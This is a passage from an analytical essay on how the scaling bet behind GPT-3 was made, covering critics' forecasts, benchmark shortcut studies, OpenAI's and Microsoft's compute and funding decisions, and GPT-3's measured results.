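Another explanation for the finding about width is that the wider networks had too little text to benefit from their size. The widest LSTM had about 41 million parameters, excluding embeddings. Four months later, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for avoiding overfitting. Under this rule, a transformer of that size needs about 2 billion tokens, roughly 25 times as many as the largest training set in the study contained. The experiment therefore could not show what would happen if network size and training data grew together.

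The study also compared its LSTMs with published results for two transformers, OpenAI's first GPT model and BERT. The transformers did no better than the LSTMs on seven of ten types of sentence, despite training on more than ten times as much text. But BERT was given only the words before the verb, although it had been trained to use the words on both sides. Another researcher had found it much more accurate when it was given both.

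If accuracy on the hard sentences had risen steadily across several sizes of transformer, that would have been evidence against the forecast. Anyone could have checked this by the end of 2019, because the test requires only the probabilities of short sentences and a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters was publicly available. In August 2020 even Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who were critics of scaling, described GPT-3's syntax as "perfectly fluent". That was an impression from generated text, which contains few of the rare constructions in the test, but it suggests that grammar was no longer an obstacle to useful models.

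### High scores from shortcuts

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied tests in which a model judges whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, but the same shortcut would lead it to conclude wrongly that the first sentence also implies "The actor was paid by the judge".

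The team wrote HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs. On half of them, this shortcut or one of two narrower versions of it gives the wrong answer. They tested four models trained on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 examples. BERT, the best of the four, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, most scores were below 10%, though guessing would give 50%. BERT was never right when the second sentence only swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Paid participants scored 76% on a sample of HANS, and three linguists scored 97%.

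*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) found a starker case. Its test gives a claim and a reason, and the model has to pick the assumption that connects them. If the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it, the right assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below untrained people.

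Niven and Kao suspected that individual words indicated the correct answers. When only one of the two assumptions contained "not", that assumption was correct 61% of the time. BERT still scored 71% when they showed it the two assumptions without the argument. They then added a copy of each item with the claim reversed, which made the other assumption correct, so that each word appeared equally often in correct and incorrect assumptions. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average fell to 50%.

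Both studies gave strong evidence that a model can score well on a test without having the ability the test was designed to measure, but neither predicted that larger models would fail. McCoy and colleagues mainly blamed the training examples, since MNLI contained 2,158 that supported the broadest shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, most of the models did very well. Niven and Kao found that BERT depended less on "not" than weaker models did and made more use of subtler patterns. This was more troubling for anyone who relied on benchmarks, because a stronger model might simply be better at finding shortcuts.

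If a model had done well on HANS without training on similar examples, that would have been evidence against this worry. McCoy and colleagues tested only the smaller version of BERT, though testing the larger one would have taken little compute.

The objection applied more to T5's scores after fine-tuning than to GPT-2's zero-shot scores. A model learns such shortcuts from labelled examples, and GPT-2 had not trained on labelled examples of the tasks. The general problem remains, since changing the names in an arithmetic problem can affect how well later models solve it.

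### The octopus and the meaning of words

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argued that a system trained only on text could not learn meaning, however much text it had. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the argument grew out of a Twitter dispute in 2018. The paper won an award at a leading conference on language technology in July 2020.

It starts from a definition. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which Bender and Koller write as a set of pairs:

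M ⊆ E × I

E contains expressions, and I contains the intentions people use them to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering the intention behind it. A language model trains only on expressions, so its training data never pairs them with intentions.

They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It can keep up small talk, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, "Cool idea, great job!" is a good enough reply. But when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words with sticks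 or bears.

Bender and Koller argued that more text would not help the octopus, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. This assumes that a system without meaning can only memorize. Someone who thinks prediction can produce general methods, such as a procedure for adding, would reject that assumption.

Bender and Koller also made an exception that weakens their conclusion. A system might learn what computer programs do from a collection that includes tests listing inputs with the correct outputs. They argued, however, that its developers would first have to give it the ability to recognize and interpret such tests. Much ordinary text has a similar structure, including worked sums and reports of what happened when someone followed a recipe. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether a model can learn to use this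 information from prediction alone.

The principle gives no date or model size at which failure should appear. Bender and Koller expected a text-only system to fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", so a defender of the principle can always say that a test the system passed was not sensitive enough. In an appendix, however, they made a forecast that others could check. They asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", got answers including seven, six and ten, and argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

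GPT-3 had already proved this forecast wrong by the time of the conference. It was a pure language model by their definition, and it could usually add even three-digit numbers. But the forecast was reasonable given the evidence from smaller models, which almost always failed at such sums. Testing one of them would probably have seemed to confirm it.

The refutation does not settle the principle, because Bender and Koller could reply that the answers to sums follow from patterns in the text. Later successes are even less decisive, because many current models also train on images and on feedback about whether their answers are correct, which both provide information beyond the form of text.

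### Marcus's test prompts

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and founder of a robotics company, based his objection on what GPT-2 actually wrote. In January 2020, in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, he praised its fluency and its ability to keep to a topic, but concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about. His prompts required it to keep track of a simple situation:

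- With two trophies on a table and one more added, GPT-2 gave the total as five.
- With one cookie on each of four plates, it counted 24 cookies.
- It correctly continued a sentence about growing up in Rome with fluent Italian, but gave someone from Hamburg fluent English and someone from Mykonos fluent Creole.

On a trial version of a benchmark that he was developing, GPT-2 was right about 20.6% of the time.

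Marcus was replying in part to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had said that perfect prediction of the next word would amount to understanding. Marcus answered that people often understand sentences they did not expect. His example shows that understanding does not require successful prediction, but Sutskever could still be right that a system could not predict perfectly without understanding.

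A month later, Marcus (2020) argued in *The Next Decade in AI* that GPT-2 lacked the mental models people use to follow a story. A person who hears that someone left clothes at the dry cleaner's keeps track of where the clothes are as the story goes on, but GPT-2 placed them "at my mom's house". Marcus proposed hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit knowledge and reasoning. He also responded to *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, which argued that general methods using more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Marcus wrote that Sutton's examples came from closed tasks such as Go and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended.

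Marcus predicted that systems without detailed internal models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right but never becoming dependable. An obvious test, which would have taken little compute, was to run his benchmark on all four sizes of GPT-2 and see whether the score rose, but he reported only one figure. His evidence showed that GPT-2 was unreliable, which OpenAI did not dispute, but it did not show how quickly larger models would improve.

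In August 2020, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reported tests of GPT-3. Marcus and Davis could not get access from OpenAI, so a colleague ran a small number of prompts for them. GPT-3 still failed to give the location of the dry cleaning. In another story, someone adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis concluded that "Too little has changed". Their article showed six failures and linked to a full list of the experiments, but it gave no success rate to compare with GPT-2's 20.6%.

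Marcus and Davis also found that GPT-3 judged the juice safe when they rewrote the story as a multiple-choice question. An optimist could say the model had the knowledge and the first prompt failed to bring it out. Marcus and Davis replied that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. Both points are fair, but the reply matters more to someone who relies on the answer.

The blogger Scott Alexander took up the forecast in *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten. He described a repeating pattern in which Marcus finds tasks that a model fails, a larger model of the same kind solves them, and critics move on to harder ones. A sequel, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, quotes Marcus's answer. Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was "genuinely better than GPT-2" and more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

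Marcus's "forever" has proved wrong as a forecast of ability. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem. His claim about internal models is harder to judge. He expected that engineers would have to design them, but a network might also form them during training. Current systems also combine language models with other software, which might count as the hybrid approach he wanted. The laboratories were betting that scaling would make models useful, which required less reliability than Marcus demanded, and he had called the knowledge of such networks "arguably useful".

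### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a researcher at Google, objected to the way the field measured progress. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at tasks it has not met before. He argued that skill at a particular task shows little about intelligence, because developers with unlimited data can give a system as much skill as they like. We take a strong human chess player to be intelligent because people have to learn chess with a general ability to learn, but a chess program's developers may have supplied its skill in some other way.

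On this definition, a larger model that does better because it has seen more text is not necessarily more intelligent. The argument does not imply that the model would be less useful. Chollet accepted skill as the right measure when a task is itself the goal, but thought it inadequate for systems that must handle situations their developers did not foresee.

To measure intelligence as he defined it, Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three examples of an input grid and the output it should produce. The solver must work out the rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, and draw the exact output for a new grid within three attempts. The puzzles require no language and little learned knowledge. Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers could not prepare for them. At least one of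 three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle.

Of the critics discussed here, Chollet was the clearest about what could prove him wrong. He wrote that no existing machine-learning technique appeared able to approach ARC. He expected a solution to search for short programs that reproduce the examples, and he thought that a system as good as people at ARC could learn a wide range of other tasks from a few demonstrations. He called these claims "highly speculative", named weaknesses in the test and invited others to look for shortcuts.

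Most of the public puzzles were available in November 2019, so OpenAI could have tested GPT-2 on them. All four sizes would probably have scored close to zero, which would have been consistent with Chollet's view but given no evidence about much larger models.

ARC-AGI-2 is a successor to ARC with the same kind of puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the benchmark's annual competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Faisal attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning and to methods that adapt a system while it works on a test. Both are closer to the route Chollet expected than to training a larger model.

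ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Chollet had suggested an interactive format in 2019 as an improvement on his own test. General-purpose language models now do well on ARC-AGI-3, but their scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory. In July 2026 OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness in September, at a cost of $26,000. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026).

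These results refute any forecast that systems built on language models could not solve new puzzles of this kind. They do not refute Chollet's definition, since such models still train on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. They also do not show how much of the improvement came from scale, because training methods and memory changed as well.

### Merity's single graphics card

Stephen Merity, an independent researcher, did not claim that large models would fail. Merity (2019), in *Single Headed Attention RNN*, worried that the field was neglecting cheaper alternatives to the transformer. He took an LSTM, added one simple attention unit, and trained it on a single graphics card in his flat. He measured the result in bits per character, a form of loss, on 100 million bytes of Wikipedia:

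| Model | Parameters (millions) | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Merity's LSTM without attention | 51 | 1.330 |
| The same with one attention unit | 52 | 1.076 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers | 41 | 1.06 |
| Transformer-XL, 18 layers | 88 | 1.03 |
| Sparse Transformer, 30 layers | 95 | 0.99 |

The model with one attention unit trained in about half a day and performed nearly as well as a transformer of similar size, although Merity had done little tuning. He suggested that transformers might owe part of their lead to the effort people had put into them, including fast software that LSTMs lacked. He argued that if researchers concentrated on models that only large laboratories could train, only those models would improve. He compared this to an imagined history in which mainframes beat small computers and everyone concluded that small computers had been a dead end.

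One comparison at a single size could not show which design would gain more from scale. Training both designs at several sizes could have shown this with little compute. Two months later, Kaplan and colleagues compared ordinary LSTMs with transformers at several sizes and found that transformers made better use of long contexts. Merity's model had attention, so the result does not strictly apply to it, but the result suggests that near-equality at 50 million parameters was a poor guide to larger models.

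Merity forecast that a result needing a cluster of machines one year would be achievable on an ordinary computer the next, because people usually find more efficient methods once they know that something is possible. This was far too optimistic for GPT-3. At the speed OpenAI measured, training it on a single V100 would have taken about 400 years, and efficiency did not improve 400-fold by 2021. The broader expectation that methods would become more efficient has held up better, if McCandlish is right that much of the recent progress in AI came from better algorithms. But Merity expected efficient methods to follow a demonstration that the result was possible, and for GPT-3's abilities that demonstration required the large training run.

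## What the laboratories decided, and on what grounds

OpenAI decided to buy far more compute before it decided to use it for language models. In 2017 its founders were planning very large clusters, mainly for game-playing systems. Language became more important to them in 2018 and 2019. By the time Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in January 2020, OpenAI already had a for-profit arm, a commitment of a billion dollars from Microsoft and, by one account, a new supercomputer.

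Much of the evidence became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was one of its main early donors. Each side released documents that helped its case, often with passages blacked out. These documents are good evidence of what people wrote at the time, but the selection may leave out other reasons for their decisions.

### Compute for games and robots

In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk that AI lacked key ideas. He thought large clusters were well worth having but mattered less than the people who produce ideas. OpenAI (2024) published this email and the ones that follow in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

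By June 2017 Sutskever was instead attributing 95% of progress to "the ability to run big experiments quickly". A large cluster had once been useful mainly for running many small experiments, so a university could compete with Google. But new methods let hundreds of chips work on a single experiment 100 times as large. OpenAI's experiments with the video game Dota 2 each used more than 1,000 processor cores, and adding more improved the results.

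A month later he proposed expanding OpenAI's cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000, for at most $12 million in equipment and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. He argued that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments, and that faster hardware would therefore let them test a wider range of ideas. He thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). But he wrote that several key ideas were still missing, and he expected researchers to find the right algorithm by experimenting with agents that compete in simulations. His plan relied on more compute, but it did not yet involve training a much larger language model.

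The same email is a reason to treat OpenAI's confidence with caution. In it, Sutskever predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AI would consistently win programming competitions, but neither had happened by July 2020.

OpenAI's plans were also far larger than its income. Its tax returns, listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), show revenue of about $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017. Cloud companies made up part of the difference. According to court filings reported by GeekWire, Sam Altman, a co-founder and later chief executive, negotiated a donation of $50 million in computing over three years from Microsoft in August 2016. In June 2017 Musk asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 10,000 servers with the latest NVIDIA GPUs to train systems for the video game Dota 2. Microsoft refused because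 of the cost, and OpenAI went to Google instead. The supercomputer that Microsoft announced in May 2020 had 10,000 GPUs, so OpenAI had wanted a machine at least that large three years earlier.

In January 2018 Brockman sent Musk a three-year plan for custom chips and a "massive AI data center". The "credible path" he described was self-play, in which systems improve by competing with each other, and he cited Dota and AlphaGo as proof that it worked. He also listed ten leading achievements in AI from the previous five years. Only two dealt with text, and both were translation systems.

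### Language and the for-profit arm

OpenAI's first GPT model appeared in June 2018. That December, Altman sent Musk an update that began with Dota and robot hands and then reported "fast progress on language". He hoped that within a year OpenAI's models could write short stories and hold a good conversation. Part of the passage is blacked out, but the rest mentions using the same kind of unsupervised learning for other hard tasks, such as recognizing images without making mistakes a person wouldn't make. Altman did not mention a plan for a model of any particular size.

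By then OpenAI was changing its structure to raise more money. In August 2018 Altman had sent Musk the terms for a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP. The terms included a warning to investors that they might lose everything and should think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation". In December Altman wrote that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Musk, who had left the board that February, replied that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions per year. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and the partnership, which capped investors' returns, in March.

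In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Fortune (2019) reported that the money would go to OpenAI's for-profit arm, that OpenAI would train its systems on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and that the two companies would develop supercomputing technology together. According to GeekWire, the agreement also gave Microsoft an option to invest another $1 billion, exclusive rights to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology.

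Microsoft's reasons had more to do with Google than with any forecast about larger models. In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott (2019), admitted he had dismissed the laboratories' work while they competed at games. He began to worry when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Microsoft had taken about six months to train its own version of BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model, even though Google had published the design. Google had meanwhile put BERT-like models into its search engine, which improved by 10 percentage points on one question-answering measure. Scott judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

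In a memo that month, Scott and the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, asked Microsoft's board to approve the investment. A key argument, according to GeekWire's report of Scott's testimony at the 2026 trial, was that Microsoft needed a customer whose demands would show what infrastructure Azure had to build. Hood expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling cloud computing than from its capped return. The investment could therefore pay off for Microsoft even if larger language models brought only modest gains.

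Nadella later gave a reason closer to the scaling bet. He testified that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models more promising than other approaches, while Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own. This account is compatible with Scott's email, but Nadella gave it after ChatGPT had made the investment look successful.

### The order of money and evidence

| Date | Decision or spending | Evidence about larger language models by then |
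|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Sutskever proposes expanding to 5,000 GPUs | The sentiment neuron and the first transformer |
| August 2018 | OpenAI drafts terms for a for-profit arm | GPT-1 |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the for-profit arm | GPT-2, in four sizes |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion | The same |
| About January 2020 | OpenAI and Microsoft complete their first supercomputer | NVIDIA's and Google's models of 8 and 11 billion parameters, and the scaling laws |
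| By May 2020 | OpenAI trains GPT-3 | Also Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model |

The date of the supercomputer comes from GeekWire's report of the 2026 testimony. According to that report, the companies built it within six months of their agreement and used it to train GPT-3. Microsoft did not announce a machine until May 2020.

The scaling laws came too late to explain why OpenAI created a for-profit arm, but they could have determined how it spent the money. OpenAI's researchers knew the results before publishing them, but the emails OpenAI released include none from the months when it planned GPT-3. It is therefore unclear whether the results led OpenAI to train a model with 175 billion parameters or supported a decision it had largely made already.

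### What OpenAI's founders and researchers recalled

Dario Amodei, who was a senior researcher at OpenAI and is now the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023) that between 2014 and 2017 he came to expect gains from scale. At Baidu, he saw speech recognition improve consistently as he added layers and data and trained for longer. He later saw the same pattern in Dota and robotics. GPT-1 convinced him that it applied to language too, because a model trained only to predict text needed just a little fine-tuning to do many other tasks.

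Other researchers considered robotics a counterexample. Amodei thought the field merely lacked data, and the pattern held within the data available. He may have been right, but a hypothesis is hard to disprove if its supporters can blame any failure on a lack of data.

Amodei set out the idea in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In Patel's 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he recalled that it listed seven things that matter:

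- the amount of compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- a training objective that keeps working at larger scale
- two conditions, related to normalization, that keep the calculations numerically stable.

Amodei dates the document to 2017 but also remembers that GPT-1 had just come out, which would put it in mid-2018. He says it was not about language models in particular. As he describes it, the document lists what a large run needs but does not predict how much better the result will be. He recalls that when he "first saw the scaling" in 2019, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that it would lead where he hoped.

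Recollections of the Dota project can be checked against the emails. At the 2026 trial, Brockman testified that the team doubled the number of processor cores every week and that the system became twice as good each time, though they expected the gains to "peter out" (Lawler and Lopatto, 2026). Sutskever's email of June 2017 confirms that more compute helped, but not that the gains were so regular. Brockman proposed a for-profit company in July 2017, before OpenAI's victory over a top Dota player that August, but Sutskever told the jury that the victory began the discussion of a for-profit, according to a news report carried by AM 870 The Answer.

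### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known general argument for scale appeared in the same month as OpenAI's for-profit arm. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that AI researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first but eventually holds back progress. General methods that can use more computation then overtake them, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He gave four examples:

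- **Chess.** In 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game.
- **Go.** The same thing happened 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search.
- **Speech recognition.** In a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later went further in the same direction.
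- **Vision.** Neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features chosen by people.

Sutton's examples give a laboratory a good reason to prefer methods that keep improving with more compute, but much less help in deciding whether to buy a particular amount of compute for a particular model. He did not estimate how much improvement a tenfold increase brings, or how long it takes. He recommended search and learning as general methods, and this advice would have supported a larger Dota system as well as a larger language model. His examples are also all successes, so they do not show how often general methods failed despite more compute.

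Sutton's argument can even be a reason to wait, because it relied on computation becoming cheaper over time, whereas OpenAI was paying to use more of it immediately. At the rates Carey used, a training run that costs $5 million today would cost $500,000 in 4 to 12 years. A laboratory that buys now needs a further reason, such as fear that a competitor will reach the same result first. OpenAI's founders and Microsoft's executives expressed that fear repeatedly in their emails.

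Measurements of language models gave OpenAI a better basis for deciding whether to buy more compute. Once Kaplan and colleagues had estimated how much the loss falls with each tenfold increase in compute, OpenAI could compare the expected improvement with the price, although it still had to guess what the improvement would be worth.

### The size of the stake

Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) estimates that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million. At the speed OpenAI measured, the run took about 3.5 million V100-hours, so this estimate implies a price of about $1.40 per V100-hour. Carey's estimates for AlphaGo Zero, doubled to match GPT-3's compute, range from about $6 million to $70 million.

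| Money available to OpenAI | Amount | A $5 million run | A $70 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2017 | $33 million | 15% | 212% |
| Donations to the nonprofit in total | About $135 million | 4% | 52% |
| Microsoft's 2019 investment | $1 billion | 0.5% | 7% |

OpenAI reported in a separate post that it had received less than $45 million in donations from Musk and more than $90 million from others. It could have paid for the run before Microsoft invested if the lower cost estimate is right, but under the higher estimate it would have had to spend about half of all the donations it ever received. With Microsoft's money, the run was a small risk under either estimate.

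Besides the final run, OpenAI had to pay for researchers, text preparation, smaller models and any failed runs. But even if the whole project cost $25 million, five times as much as a $5 million run, that would have been 2.5% of Microsoft's investment. With so small a share at stake, a 50% chance of success, like the one Amodei remembers, would have been good enough if success was worth more than twice the cost.

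OpenAI could also have stopped along the way. It trained GPT-1 and GPT-2 before GPT-3, and could judge the results of each before committing more. During the large run, the team could compare the loss with the value predicted by Kaplan and colleagues' formula for a model of that size after a given number of steps. If the loss had been far above the prediction after a tenth of a $5 million run, OpenAI could have stopped with about $500,000 spent. It could also have tested saved checkpoints on language tasks, though early checkpoints would not have shown an ability that appears only late in training.

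Microsoft also invested in steps. It followed its first $1 billion with up to $2 billion in March 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023. By 2022 Altman was telling employees that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to justify the next investment.

Other commitments would have been harder to reverse. OpenAI had given Microsoft exclusive cloud rights and a licence to its technology. Major changes to the partnership needed approval from the investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. If GPT-3 had disappointed, OpenAI would have lost little on the training run, but its dominant investor would still have expected commercial results.

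### Why Google and DeepMind did not build GPT-3 first

Google had far more hardware than OpenAI. In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI laboratories, had about 100,000 GPUs, while OpenAI had 600. That same year DeepMind, Google's other main laboratory, used about half as much compute on AlphaGo Zero as OpenAI later used on GPT-3.

Branwen's explanation was that neither Google Brain nor DeepMind believed in scaling as OpenAI did. He described Google Brain as too practical to fund such a speculative project. He said DeepMind held a "weak scaling hypothesis": it expected to build intelligence piece by piece, inventing the right algorithm for each part and enlarging it only once it worked. As evidence, he pointed out that by late October 2020, five months after GPT-3 appeared, nobody else had published a dense model larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter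 Turing-NLG. Five months is a short time to plan, train and publish a model of that size, so the lack of one is weak evidence of disbelief.

Google's publications contradict the simplest version of his claim. The T5 team studied the effect of scale directly. The Meena team thought lowering perplexity might lead to human quality, and used more than a third as much compute as GPT-3. Scott, writing as a competitor in June 2019, said that Google Brain and DeepMind, as well as OpenAI, had impressed him with the "scale of their ambition".

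But Google used its compute differently. Meena had only 2.6 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, its compute corresponds to about 7 trillion tokens, or more than 100 passes over its training text. Under the rule that Kaplan and colleagues published a month after Meena's training, the best model for the same compute would have had roughly 140 billion parameters. Google was therefore willing to do a training run approaching GPT-3's in compute, but not yet to use that compute on a much larger model.

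Google also had practical reasons to prefer smaller models. The cost of running a model grows with its number of parameters, which matters a great deal to a company that wants to use one in its search engine, and GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters as BERT-large. Google's researchers also judged their models mostly after fine-tuning, on benchmarks such as SuperGLUE, where T5 had left little room for a larger model to do better. These reasons fit Branwen's description of Google Brain as practical, and researchers there could have held them without rejecting scaling.

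His description of DeepMind is more convincing, because it fits AlphaGo Zero, where DeepMind spent heavily once it had an algorithm that worked. But it also fits OpenAI in 2017, when Sutskever wanted more hardware to help find the missing algorithms. The two laboratories' views seem to have diverged after OpenAI had trained GPT-1 and GPT-2 and seen what they could do.

Branwen also gave a reason unrelated to belief. DeepMind had Google's money and a research programme that seemed to be working, whereas OpenAI could not win by copying it and so had less to lose by trying something unusual. Altman similarly wrote to Musk in October 2020, months after GPT-3, that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars.

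Branwen expected OpenAI's competitors to be too set in their ways to follow until it was too late. By 2022 DeepMind had trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Google had trained PaLM, with 540 billion.

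## What GPT-3 tested

The GPT-3 paper tested a forecast that OpenAI's researchers had already published. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they expected larger language models to do better than existing ones, and they gave power-law formulas for how much the loss would fall. In May, Brown and colleagues reported results for GPT-3, a model more than 100 times as large as any in that study. They had trained models of several sizes to find out whether the power law would hold, both for loss and for performance on language tasks.

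The GPT-3 paper's list of contributions credits Kaplan and McCandlish with initially predicting that a giant model would keep improving, and with applying the scaling laws to decisions about model size and data. The laws therefore influenced the design, although the list does not date the prediction.

### Eight models and three kinds of prompt

OpenAI trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each processed 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text. All eight used nearly the same design as GPT-2, except that alternate layers had a form of attention that needs less compute. Differences between the models therefore come almost entirely from size. The largest model is 13 times the size of the next largest, so a change anywhere in that gap shows up only at 175 billion parameters.

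Brown and colleagues tested each model with zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts. A one-shot prompt contains one worked example, and a few-shot prompt contains as many as fit in the 2,048 tokens the model can process at once. Few-shot scores involve some tuning, because the team often tried different numbers of examples on separate questions, then ran the test with the number that worked best.

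### The loss curve

Henighan and colleagues later published the curve for the GPT-3 family. With compute C in petaflop/s-days, it is very close to the January law:

January 2020: loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

GPT-3 family: loss = (3.47 × 10⁸ / C)^0.048

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 10.9% under the January 2020 scaling law and by 10.5% under the GPT-3 paper's later fit. At GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the two formulas give losses of 1.76 and 1.73 nats per token. These values are close partly by luck, because the two studies measured loss on different text, but the slopes are comparable.

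The trend held for about two orders of magnitude beyond the January measurements. Brown and colleagues saw "only a slight (if any) departure" from the power law, though they wrote that the curve might be bending slightly. This was the clearest success of the scaling bet, and informed people had doubted that the trend would continue. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen recalled that results such as Megatron-LM, T5 and Turing-NLG had led him to expect the curve to bend by about 100 billion parameters, despite the scaling laws.

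OpenAI could not repeat the comparison on WikiText-103, because almost all of it was in GPT-3's training text. The perplexities of 6.4 and 8.6 that earlier models implied for this size therefore went unchecked. The main remaining test set was Penn Treebank, which predates the modern internet. GPT-3 lowered the best zero-shot perplexity there from GPT-2's 35.8 to 20.5, a 16% reduction in loss per word.

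### Tasks that improved steadily

The paper's summary chart, which *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduced, shows average accuracy across 42 benchmarks. The average rises with model size for all three kinds of prompt, and fastest for few-shot prompts. Brown and colleagues warned against treating this average as a rigorous measure, and the effect of model size varied greatly between tasks. The table gives few-shot scores for three of the models, whose sizes are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so a task that improves steadily should gain a similar amount at each step.

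| Task | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, average score | 60.0 | 66.9 | 73.2 | 89.0 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 54.9 | 71.3 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 32.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions, factual questions | 9.7 | 21.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 4.2 | 27.3 | 67.2 | – |
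| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 2.9 | 7.1 | 29.2 | – |
| ANLI, whether one sentence implies another | about 33 | about 33 | 40.2 | 48.3 |
| Reversing the letters of a word | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |

GPT-3 was given only a handful of examples of each task. On TriviaQA, it beat a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents, but it scored below the best fine-tuned systems on most other established benchmarks.

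GPT-3 did much better on the tasks where GPT-2 had been weak. With zero-shot prompts, the reading-comprehension score rose from 55 to 81.5, accuracy on Natural Questions from 4.1% to 14.6%, and the score for translating French into English from 11.5 to 21.2. Few-shot prompts raised the translation score further, to 39.2. Size was not the only cause, since OpenAI had removed non-English pages from GPT-2's training text, whereas 7% of the words in GPT-3's were in other languages.

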